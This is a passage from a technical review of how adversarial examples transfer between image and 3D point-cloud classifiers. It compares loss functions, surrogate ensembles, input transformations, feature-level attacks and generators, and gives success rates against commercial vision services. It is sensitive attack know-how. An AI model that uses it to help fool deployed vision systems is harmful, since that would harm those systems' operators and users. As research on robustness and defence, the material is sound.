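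The most serious confusion arises when researchers craft targeted attacks but score them as untargeted ones. In *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu and Hu (2021) say they focus on targeted attacks because these are harder, and their loss pulls each cloud towards a target class. But they count an attack as successful if it fools the victim model, whether or not the model predicts the target label. By this measure, they report that their full method transfers to unseen networks in 40% to 77% of cases. If these were targeted success rates, they would be more than ten times the best rate that Zhang and colleagues found.

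The rates of 40% to 77% are most likely shares of clouds that the victim misread in any way. In *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack*, a later paper that shares two authors with the first, Hu, Liu and Hu (2024) state that they test untargeted attacks. Their table includes three older attacks that are also in the first paper. The figures for the attack by Xiang and colleagues differ, but those for the other two match for almost all of the same pairs of networks. GeoA, for example, transfers from PointNet to PointNet++ in 11.59% of cases in the first paper and 11.6% in the second.

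### Stronger attacks and the missing target

Since the kNN results, researchers have greatly improved untargeted transfer between point-cloud networks. Zhang and colleagues are among the few who have tested whether any of this helps with a chosen label. They suspected that the attack was overfitting to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that other networks don't share, so they stretched or skewed the cloud at random during the search so that only changes that survive such distortions would remain useful.

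Stretching and skewing raised the success rate of untargeted attacks crafted on PointNet from 11.0% to 26.3% on PointNet++ and from 10.2% to 21.7% on DGCNN. For targeted attacks on the same two victims, the rate rose only from 0.65% to 0.77% and from 1.18% to 1.34%, gains of three and four shapes. The targeted rate fell in three of the 12 pairs of different networks. The overfitting that stretching and skewing can reduce evidently limited the untargeted attack, but it was not the main reason the target label failed to transfer.

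Hu and colleagues achieved much higher transfer rates with untargeted attacks, fooling unseen networks in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the pair of models. During the search, they blend each cloud with shapes from other classes, using the shapes' coarse and fine components because adding the coordinates of two clouds would wreck the geometry. The blending steers a cloud towards the boundaries of other classes, but any wrong label counts as a success.

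Pang and colleagues observed that networks of different designs rely on much the same parts of a shape, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane, so they instead built an attack that concentrates on damaging the features behind those parts. With the smaller of their two limits on how far a point may move, the attack transferred in 17.6% to 88.9% of cases. Nearly all of this transfer comes from the extra term in the loss. Adding it raised the share of clouds crafted on PointNet that fooled DGCNN from 0.2% to 37.5%. Six newer networks also misclassified 29% to 68% of the clouds crafted on PointNet.

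All of these tests were untargeted too, and the method doesn't extend to a target class in any obvious way. Damaging an airplane's wings and tail makes it harder to recognize for every network that relies on those parts, but it doesn't steer them all toward a chosen label such as "chair".

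## Why do two models agree that an input is wrong but not on the wrong label?

Two networks that both misclassify an altered photograph often give it the same wrong label when the attack doesn't target a particular label. Liu and colleagues found that, for untargeted attacks crafted on VGG-16, the two networks in a pair gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of the photographs they both misclassified, although 999 wrong labels were available. Pairs of ResNets agreed in 33% of cases on average and other pairs in 18%. Only a little of this agreement comes from labels that every network overuses on distorted pictures, above all "jigsaw puzzle". VGG-16 and ResNet-50 agreed 23% of the time, compared with about 2% if their most common wrong labels had occurred independently.

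A wrong label can therefore transfer. In that experiment, each of the other four networks gave the same wrong label as VGG-16 on 15 to 19 of the 100 photographs. When Liu and colleagues chose the target class themselves, with the same surrogate and changes of about the same size, the other networks gave the chosen label to only one or two photographs in 100. An explanation has to account for why models agree fairly often on a wrong label that the attack happened to reach, but only about a tenth as often on a distant one that the attacker picked.

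### Leaving one region and entering another

One explanation is that models have similar boundaries around the correct label but divide the space beyond them differently. Liu and colleagues mapped how five networks label altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The photograph is at the centre of each map. The horizontal axis shows how much of VGG-16's gradient is added or subtracted, and the vertical axis shows the same for a random pattern at right angles to that gradient. On every map, a closed curve around the centre encloses the points that the network still labels "anemone fish", and the five curves nearly coincide. The labels outside the curves match much less well. Just beyond the curve in the gradient direction, all three ResNets return "orange", but farther out the labels differ between networks, even among the ResNets.

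A two-dimensional example shows why this favours the untargeted attacker. Suppose the true-class regions of the surrogate and the victim are discs centred on the photograph, with radii of 10 and 11. A move of 12 units in any direction leaves both discs. Suppose the surrogate's target region is a disc of radius 2 centred 15 units to the east, and the victim's is a disc of radius 1 centred 3 units north of that point. A targeted attack that reaches the exact centre of the surrogate's target region still misses the victim's by 2 units. But it has left both true-class regions, so it counts as an untargeted success on the victim. A real photograph can move in more than 100,000 independent directions instead of two, so there are many more ways for the victim's target region to lie off the attacker's path.

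The maps also contain very few labels. ResNet-50's map has 9, those of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 have 10 each, and those of ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet have 21 each. Each map, a flat slice through the photograph, therefore lacks at least 979 of the 1,000 labels, so a target class picked at random is almost certainly missing. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why single-step attacks, which search only along a line, rarely reach the target class even on the surrogate.

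To find a target region, they drew another map that included the direction from the photograph to a version optimised for one target class on four surrogate networks at once. The surrogates' target regions overlap well because the attack was designed to reach all of them. The victim, ResNet-101, was not used in the design. Its target region has almost the same centre as the others but a much smaller area, so in this case an attack that went well inside the surrogates' regions could still reach it. With a single surrogate, the two networks' regions probably lie farther apart, since making the changes a third larger hardly raised targeted transfer.

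All of these maps come from one photograph, and the real boundaries are more irregular than a few closed curves. VGG-16's map has a small hole near the centre where only that network is wrong, so an attack that stops there does not fool the other networks. Along VGG-16's gradient from another photograph, ResNet-152 switched between wrong and correct labels several times before giving only wrong ones.

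### Small overlaps between gradients

The matching boundaries are surprising because the networks' gradients point in very different directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between different networks. This is still more than chance, because two random directions in the space of 224 × 224 colour images typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative.

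A small overlap between the two models' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer if the change to the image is large. If the cosine is 0.02, moving a photograph by 23 brightness levels per value along the surrogate's gradient also moves it by about 0.5 levels along the victim's. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on Inception v3 used changes that work out at about 0.16 levels to cause any error, 0.47 to reach an average target class and 1.1 to reach the least likely one. By this estimate, the overlap is ample for an untargeted attack and marginal or too small for a targeted one. The smaller changes that Liu and colleagues tried, of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, would move the photograph by only about 0.03 levels along the victim's gradient, and they rarely caused even an untargeted error on another network. The estimate is rough because it uses distances from a different network and assumes that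 each gradient is constant along the whole path and that gradients towards a target class overlap as much as the others do.

### What the theory guarantees

Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a theory. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients are more alike and the surrogate's loss has fewer local peaks and dips, according to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Yang and colleagues then proved lower and upper bounds on transfer in *TRS* (2021).

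Their lower bound for a targeted attack uses the following terms. F is the surrogate, G is the victim and L_F and L_G are their losses. The attack turns x into x' by moving it a distance of at most ε, and it reaches the target class t on the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α. The models' error rates on unaltered inputs are η_F and η_G. Both losses are β-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. S is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. The probability that both models classify x correctly and both label x' as t is then at least

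(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S)

The two remaining terms compare the loss before and after the attack, relative to the steepness of the gradient:

c_F = max over x of [min over k of L_F(x', k) − L_F(x, t) + βε²/2] / |∇L_F(x, t)|

c_G = min over x of [min over k of L_G(x', k) − L_G(x, t) − βε²/2] / |∇L_G(x, t)|

Yang and colleagues conclude that similar gradients favour transfer, because as the gradients become more alike, S rises, the last term of the bound shrinks and the guaranteed transfer rate goes up.

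The guarantee itself turns out to be empty. Suppose that the attack always works on the surrogate and that neither model makes mistakes on unaltered inputs, so that α, η_F and η_G are all zero. The bound simplifies to

[c_G − c_F − ε√(2 − 2S)] / (c_G + ε)

On any input where the attack works, smoothness implies that c_F is at least the distance the attack moves along the surrogate's gradient and c_G is at most the distance it moves along the victim's. These two distances can differ by at most ε√(2 − 2S), so the numerator is never positive. Yang and colleagues assume that c_G is small, which makes the denominator positive. Failed attacks and ordinary mistakes can only lower the bound. The theorem's lower bound on the transfer rate is therefore never above zero, even when the victim is an exact copy of the surrogate.

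The upper bound is

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S')/2)) − βε²]

where ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, B is a limit on the length of any loss gradient, S' is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model has for the target class on any unaltered input. This bound holds only if the denominator is positive, which restricts it to weak attacks. In the four-class example of the cup, the loss for "rifle" starts at 5.67. If the gradients were at right angles, a positive denominator would mean that the attack leaves at least 41% of that loss in place. "Rifle" would then have a probability of at most 9.5%, and the winning label out of four always has at least 25%.

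The upper bound is still useful for comparing the two goals. Yang and colleagues' version for untargeted attacks differs from the targeted version only in ℓ, which becomes the lowest loss of any wrong label (0.87 in the cup example, for "coffee mug"). Gradient similarity enters both versions in the same way, so the theory attributes the difference between the goals to how far the loss has to fall. This is the geometric explanation expressed as loss instead of distance.

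Measurements support the theory better than the bounds do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates in many different ways and replaced the theorem's worst cases with averages they could measure. They measured smoothness as the strongest curvature of the loss around each image, and similarity as the average cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients. Together, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation between surrogates in how well attacks transferred, depending on the victim and the size of the change. For small changes to CIFAR-10 images, similarity was by far the better predictor. Smoothness became more important as the changes grew, because the gradient at the starting image has to stay accurate over a longer distance.

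### Features that models share

A third explanation concerns the patterns that networks use to recognise a class. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, build on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who call any number that a network computes from an image a feature. For a task with two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it is correlated with the class:

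average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker can make within a distance ε:

average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all |δ| ≤ ε is at least γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. For example, a dog's overall shape might be a robust feature and the fine texture of its nose a non-robust one.

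Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment to show that attacks exploit such features, and Springer and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10. They gave each training photograph a random new label, then altered the photograph slightly so that an existing network returned that label. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled. A new network trained on them from scratch classified 46.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 10% by chance. The small changes must therefore have contained real information about the target classes, since almost nothing else in the training photographs matched their labels. Some visible traces of the target class might have slipped in, so Springer and colleagues also ran a stricter version in which the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong class. The new network still classified 21.9% of ordinary photographs correctly.

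Even if a targeted attack adds real features of the target class, other models may not respond to them. Springer and colleagues suggest that many small patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat, predict the same class equally well, and that each network learns its own selection. The new network in the experiment learned from the altered pictures, so it picked up the patterns that the existing network used. A victim model has already learned its own selection, which may not include the patterns the attacker added. An untargeted attack depends less on the two models sharing patterns, because it can succeed by disrupting evidence for the true class or by adding evidence for any other.

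To test how far networks share features, researchers adjusted an unrelated photograph until one network's internal features matched those of, for example, a picture of a dog. If a second network also labels the result "dog", it must rely on similar features. When the first network was an ordinary one, a separately trained ResNet-50 gave the expected label to 58.3% of such pictures. The rate rose to 79.9% when the first network had gone through mild adversarial training, which means training on attacked images to resist small attacks. With much stronger adversarial training, it fell to 56.3%. Ordinary networks therefore share more features with slightly robust networks than with one another.

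### Slightly robust surrogates

Targeted attacks should therefore transfer better from a slightly robust surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this prediction on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes. They crafted the attacks on versions of ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained at different strengths, where strength is the largest Euclidean distance that the training attacks could move an image. They also altered photographs so that the surrogate's internal features resembled those it produces for a different photograph, then measured how closely the victim's features for the two photographs matched. The table gives both results, with feature match as average cosine similarity.

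| Victim | Target label, ordinary surrogate | Target label, trained at 0.1 | Target label, trained at 1 | Feature match, ordinary | Feature match, 0.1 | Feature match, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 |
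| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

Even the ordinary surrogate does far better here than Liu and colleagues' surrogates did, mostly because the attack method is stronger. Mild adversarial training of the surrogate roughly doubles the targeted success rate on VGG-16 and raises it more than eightfold on ViT. It also makes the attack work to some extent on CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions rather than sort them into ImageNet's classes.

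In every row, the surrogate with the highest targeted success rate also has the closest feature match, which is good evidence for the feature explanation. But the match is a poor guide to differences between victims. It is much higher on CLIP than on EfficientNet-B4, yet the ordinary surrogate's target label transferred to EfficientNet-B4 about 100 times as often. Networks probably differ in how similar their features are for any two photographs, so the match is informative only when compared within a row.

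Springer and colleagues' earlier paper reports that slightly robust surrogates help untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 a little and targeted attacks a great deal. This would suggest that shared features matter especially for the label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' results allow a closer check because they tested both kinds of attack with the same surrogates, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The table averages their results over four victim models, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The odds are successes divided by failures.

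| Images | Goal | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | any error | 81% | 87% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | target label | 46% | 60% | 1.8 |
| ImageNette | any error | 27% | 58% | 3.7 |
| ImageNette | target label | 10% | 28% | 3.6 |

With robust surrogates, the targeted attack gained 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and the untargeted attack only 6, but the untargeted attack started at 81% and had little room to improve. On ImageNette, where it had plenty of room, it gained 31 points and the targeted attack 18. In terms of odds, the two attacks benefit about equally. The larger gain for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 is therefore at least partly a ceiling effect, and the benefit of robust surrogates doesn't by itself explain why the label is so much harder to transfer than the error. Both datasets have only ten classes,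 and the balance could be different with 1,000.

### Telling the explanations apart

Adversarial training both smooths a network's loss and changes its features, so the success of slightly robust surrogates fits both the theoretical explanation and the feature-based one. Several other findings would be expected under any of the three explanations: small changes transfer poorly, related networks share more wrong labels, and attacks on several surrogates transfer better than attacks on one.

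A smooth loss evidently doesn't help an attacker if the surrogate's gradients point in the wrong direction. Label smoothing trains a network to be less certain of the correct answer, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it makes the loss smoother. But in the same CIFAR-10 test, surrogates trained this way had an untargeted success rate of 50%, compared with 81% for ordinary ones, and a targeted rate of 11%, compared with 46%. Label smoothing had also reduced the average cosine between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047.

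Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which small shifts barely raise the loss, instead raised the cosine to 0.196, the untargeted rate to 97% and the targeted rate to 78%, well above the 60% that adversarial training achieved. A surrogate therefore doesn't need to train on attacked images to transfer a label well. This counts against any version of the feature explanation in which only adversarial training produces widely shared features. On ImageNette, however, sharpness-aware minimisation had a targeted rate of 25%, slightly below the 28% for adversarial training.

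The best surrogate also depends on the victim. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 don't transfer to strongly robust victims. They also found that success against such victims rises with the surrogate's robustness, but that too much robustness lowers success against ordinary victims. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report a similar effect for untargeted attacks in *RobustBlack*, where robust surrogates raised success rates against robust victims by an average of 6.49 percentage points. Smoothness, or any other property of the surrogate alone, can't explain why the ranking of surrogates changes with the victim, but gradient similarity and shared features can because they describe a pair of models. These two may even describe the same thing, since networks that respond to the same patterns will tend to have similar gradients.

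Djilani and colleagues also warn that researchers have tested most theories of transfer with large changes or on weakly defended models. One of the strongest untargeted attacks in their benchmark succeeded in 87.39% of cases before the victim had a defence from 2020, and in 2.17% afterwards. The matching boundaries on Liu and colleagues' maps come from five undefended networks, so a robust victim may well still label an input correctly after it has changed enough to fool a surrogate.

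A wrong label that the attack produces by accident transfers about ten times as often as one the attacker picks. The geometric explanation accounts for this directly, because the accidental label belongs to a region just across a boundary that the models share, while the chosen label may lie far beyond it. Overlapping gradients and shared features don't explain the difference on their own, though features may help to decide which regions are close. For example, an anemone fish is orange, so a small change that makes it look less like a fish could easily leave "orange" as the next best answer for several networks. In the most plausible account, similar gradients and shared features determine how much of an attack reaches the victim model, and the distance to the label determines how much is needed.

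Zhang, Hu and colleagues computed gradient similarity from the loss for the true label, whose gradient an untargeted attack follows. A targeted attack follows the gradient of the loss for the target class, so comparing that gradient between models would test this account more directly. If the target-class gradients overlap as much as the true-label gradients do, distance explains most of the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. If they overlap less, the direction toward the target class also differs between models, and a larger change along the surrogate's gradient would do little to help.

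## What makes a chosen label carry over between image models?

In 2016, Liu and colleagues crafted targeted attacks on one ImageNet network, and the other networks returned the chosen label for 1.6% of the photographs. A more recent attack averages 83% with smaller changes to the images. Researchers achieved most of this improvement through a series of remedies, each for a different suspected cause of failure. The gain from each remedy therefore gives a rough idea of how much that cause matters.

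### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attack that exploits the quirks of one surrogate should transfer better if it has to work on several. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked four of their five networks together and kept the fifth as the victim. If p_1 to p_4 are the probabilities that the four surrogates give the target class, the attack minimises

−log[(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) / 4]

The table compares the results with the best that any single surrogate achieved on the same victim.

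| Victim | Target label, best single surrogate | Target label, four surrogates | Any error, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

The targeted changes were larger than before, at about 30 brightness levels per value instead of 23. But single-surrogate attacks of about that size had reached 5% at most, so size doesn't explain the gain, and overfitting to the surrogate must have been a major cause of the failure. Some of the gain probably also comes from similarity between the surrogates and the attacked network. Each ResNet had two closely related networks among its surrogates, and the ResNets returned the target label more than twice as often as the other two networks did. The untargeted attack scored almost perfectly with changes of only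 about 17 levels.

Averaging the probabilities has a weakness, because the average can be fairly high even if one surrogate gives the target class almost no probability. VGG-16 returned the target label for 97% to 99% of the photographs whenever it was a surrogate, but the other networks did so for only 63% to 90%.

The extra surrogates also helped on Clarifai, the commercial service. Liu and colleagues judged that 76% of the photographs crafted on four surrogates received labels unrelated to the true content, compared with 57% of those crafted on VGG-16 alone. The share they judged to have labels close to the target class rose proportionally far more, from 2% to 18%. For example, a photograph of a rosehip with the target "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Even so, about three in four of the photographs that misled Clarifai received labels that were not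 close to the target.

### A gradient that fades

The loss function may also limit transfer. As in the example of the cup, cross-entropy raises the target logit at a rate of 1 − p_t and lowers every other logit z_j at a rate of p_j. For "rifle", the target's rate started at 0.997. Once the target's probability reaches 99.9%, that rate is only 0.001, and the rates for all the other logits add up to 0.001 as well. The surrogate usually becomes this confident within a few steps. The loss then provides little gradient for continuing the attack, although the victim may still be far from returning the target label.

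Li, Deng and colleagues argue in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) that momentum makes this worse. An attack with momentum follows a running total of its gradients rather than just the latest one, which smooths its path. The usual version first rescales every gradient to the same size, so a weak late gradient counts as much as a strong early one. Li and colleagues found that successive changes to the image then became nearly identical. This suits an untargeted attack, which only has to keep moving away from the true class, but a targeted attack has to keep adjusting its direction.

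Their remedy replaces cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

Here u is the list of logits, rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is a list with almost 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. The point v lies just inside the edge of a ball of radius 1. Distances grow without limit towards that edge, so the gradient strengthens rather than fades as the attack approaches the target class. A second term penalises outputs that stay too close to the true label. Li and colleagues attacked five surrogates at once for 20 steps, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels. On a sixth network, the average targeted success rate rose from 29.1% to 35.9% with the new distance and to 38.0% with both terms.

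A simpler change turned out to work better. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, dropped the softmax function and used the negative of the target's logit as the loss:

L = −z_t

This loss raises the target logit at a constant rate of 1, however confident the surrogate becomes. The attack also runs for 300 steps, whereas earlier attacks usually stopped at 20 or fewer. The table gives targeted success rates for changes of up to 16 levels.

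| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 | Poincaré and second term, 20 | Poincaré and second term, 300 | Logit, 20 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
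| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 11.2% |

After 20 steps the three losses are hard to tell apart in most rows, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the advantage of the logit loss. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, and researchers had used the same short runs for targeted attacks, which need many more steps. Stopping early had also made the Poincaré method look better than cross-entropy. In a test with several related surrogates, it led by 5 percentage points after 20 steps but trailed by 3 after 100.

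### Is fading the whole explanation?

The fading gradient can't fully explain these results. The attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared rescale each gradient before adding it to a running total, then use only the sign of that total to move every pixel value by a fixed amount. A gradient a thousand times smaller therefore produces the same step. Rounding may contribute, since single-precision arithmetic stores any probability above about 0.99999997 as exactly 1, which makes the gradient at the target logit zero.

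The two losses also point in different directions. Let q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t) be the share of the remaining probability that a rival label j holds. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture is then

∇L = (1 − p_t) · [(sum over rivals j of q_j ∇z_j) − ∇z_t]

After rescaling removes the factor in front, the cross-entropy gradient still raises the target logit and lowers its rivals, mainly the few that are strongest on the surrogate. The logit loss only raises the target. If the victim has different strong rivals, lowering the surrogate's strongest rivals is partly wasted. Zhao and colleagues also found that Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the target with its single strongest rival, did consistently worse than the logit loss. That fits this account, although Carlini and Wagner's loss can also stop providing a gradient once the target has a sufficient lead.

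The logit loss ignores the other labels, which also has a drawback. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that this loss keeps increasing the target's lead for longer than cross-entropy does, but over a long run it also raises the logits of many other labels considerably. Later methods therefore return to cross-entropy and adjust the logits first, so that p_t approaches 1 more slowly. One version, in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), has higher targeted success rates than the plain logit loss. Transfer seems to depend on the target's lead continuing to grow, whichever formula produces that.

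The choice of loss also affects how much harder a distant target is to transfer. Zhao and colleagues varied how highly the surrogate ranked the target label for the original photograph.

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

This agrees with the geometric explanation, since success falls steadily under both losses as the target label gets further from the photograph. But it falls by 65 percentage points with cross-entropy and only 31 with the logit loss, so about half of the drop seen with cross-entropy comes from a poor choice of loss rather than the label's distance. Cross-entropy is the better choice only when the target is the runner-up label, where a targeted attack is almost the same as an untargeted one.

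Zhao and colleagues then tested Google Cloud Vision much as Liu and colleagues had tested Clarifai, using 100 photographs crafted on four networks of different designs. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted a targeted success if the target class, or something close to it in meaning, appeared anywhere on the list, and an untargeted success if the true class did not appear. Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised the targeted rate from 7% to 18% but left the untargeted rate at 51%.

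### Changing the picture between steps

None of these losses works well without input diversity, which means randomly resizing the altered picture and padding it back to full size before computing each gradient. As with the random stretching of point clouds, the aim is to keep only changes that survive the distortion. Zhao and colleagues tested input diversity, momentum, and a method that approximates averaging over shifted copies of the picture. When each was used alone, input diversity produced substantial targeted transfer and the other two made little difference. Momentum steadies the updates but doesn't make their direction any less specific to the surrogate.

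How much input diversity helps depends heavily on the victim and on the rest of the attack, including the surrogate. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports results for a momentum attack crafted on ResNet-50, with random target classes and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. Without input diversity, the target label appeared on Inception-v3 in 0.6% of cases and on the transformer Swin-B in 0.2%. Input diversity raised these rates to only 1.2% and 0.7%, so the attack still almost always failed. With an adversarially trained surrogate, input diversity lowered the success rate from 5.2% to 3.6% on Inception-v3 and from 2.7% to 1.8% on Swin-B.

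In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) investigated why varied inputs help. Well-trained networks tend to agree on which ordinary pictures resemble one another, and transfer depends on this similarity between the models. To measure it, the researchers found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 pictures in the surrogate's features and in the victim's, then counted the overlap. On pictures altered by a plain targeted attack, the overlap shrank quickly as the attack went on. Suitable transformations of the input kept the surrogate's features closer to those it computes for ordinary pictures, and the overlap shrank less.

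Among 12 basic transformations, simple scaling helped a targeted attack most. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute this to developers nearly always training image classifiers on randomly cropped and rescaled pictures. Most models therefore learn to recognise a class at many sizes, so a pattern that still works on the surrogate after rescaling is likely to work on the victim too. Their attack is built around scaling, but also uses a few other transformations and rescales parts of the picture separately. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changes of up to 16 levels and 900 steps, unseen models returned the target label in 83.0% of cases on average, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier transformation method.

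The best untargeted attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, also crafted on ResNet-50, fooled seven other ordinarily trained networks in 90.6% to 98.8% of cases. The two results come from different victim models, so they don't give an exact gap. But an untargeted attack used to succeed about 50 times as often as a targeted one, and on undefended ImageNet models its advantage may now be less than a quarter.

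Byun and colleagues used a 3D scene to vary the input. At each step, their attack renders the altered picture on the surface of a 3D object and computes the gradient from that view. According to Liu, Peng and colleagues, the hypothesis was that a picture that still works across different shapes and viewpoints would also work better across models. The result is still a flat picture, and the objects are used only while making it. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports an average gain of 6 percentage points over this method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 steps. Its attack makes the surrogate's features for part of the altered picture resemble those for the whole, so the target's pattern has to be recognisable even in a fragment. Both methods push the attack towards a version of the target class that doesn't depend on a single arrangement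 of pixels.

### Aiming at features instead of the label

The remedies so far change how the attacker reaches the surrogate's output. Other researchers suspected that the output was a poor guide, because a network's last layers adapt general features to that model. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) targeted a middle layer instead. For each class, they trained a small network to estimate, from that layer's features alone, the probability that a picture belonged to the class. The attack then changed the picture until the chosen class's network gave a high probability.

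The tests used DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, with target classes chosen at random from all 1,000 and changes of up to 16 levels. The table shows transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

| Attack | Any error | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 45.5% | 2.2% |
| Middle layer: resemble the target class | 64.3% | 18.1% |
| … and stop resembling the true class | 91.9% | 23.4% |
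| … or move far from the original features | 81.7% | 30.9% |

One attack caused the most errors, but a different one best transferred the label. As with point clouds, removing evidence for the true class doesn't by itself make the victim model choose the target class. The best layer was near the middle of each network. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent classes and that later ones process them in ways specific to the model.

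Their results show that middle layers contain information that transfers, but not that an attacker has to use them. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit loss with a later version of the feature method, with no limit on the size of the change. When images made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, the logit loss reached the target in 84.1% of cases and the feature method in 65.8%. The momentum attack in the table above used the output layer without varied inputs or a long run, so part of its failure came from how it used that layer.

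Generative attacks go further and learn what the whole target class looks like. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, a network that takes any photograph and adds a pattern for one target class in a single pass. They compared the surrogate's outputs for the altered photographs with its outputs for 1,300 real photographs of the target class, and adjusted the generator to make the two distributions match. The generator therefore learned from many examples of the class rather than from a single boundary on the surrogate. They also trained it to match outputs for rotated, cropped and recoloured photographs, and to reproduce the similarities among real pictures of the class.

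Using real pictures of the target class helps most when the surrogate is poor. VGG networks are poor surrogates for targeted attacks, and an attack using the logit loss on VGG-16 produced the target label on ResNet-50 in only 11.2% of cases. With the closely related VGG-19, Naseer and colleagues reached 42.9% on ResNet-50 and 32.6% on a wider ResNet, the latter 16 times the rate of the best attack that optimised each photograph separately. The real pictures evidently provided information that the surrogate's gradient alone did not.

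With a better surrogate, the advantage mostly disappears. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches using ResNet-50 alone and then four ResNets together.

| Largest change | Victim | Generator, one surrogate | Logit, one surrogate | Generator, four surrogates | Logit, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 16 levels | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
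| 8 levels | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 levels | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

Training a separate generator for each class also takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* describes one generator that handles many target classes. Using one surrogate, it produces the target class in an average of 51.1% of cases against six ordinarily trained networks and 36.4% against three adversarially trained ones. A later generator, CGNC, uses CLIP's encoding of a text description of the class to guide what it generates.

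In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues also blame earlier failures on too little information about the target class's distribution. But Liu, Peng and colleagues object that generators often learn from the victim model's training data, so the attacker isn't really attacking an unknown model. They report that their own attack transfers better without extra data than methods that use between 50,000 and 1.2 million images. Information about the distribution can therefore help, but an attacker with a good surrogate and varied inputs doesn't need it. Attackers can also use slightly robust surrogates to obtain features that many models share.

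### Does the attack simply draw the target class?

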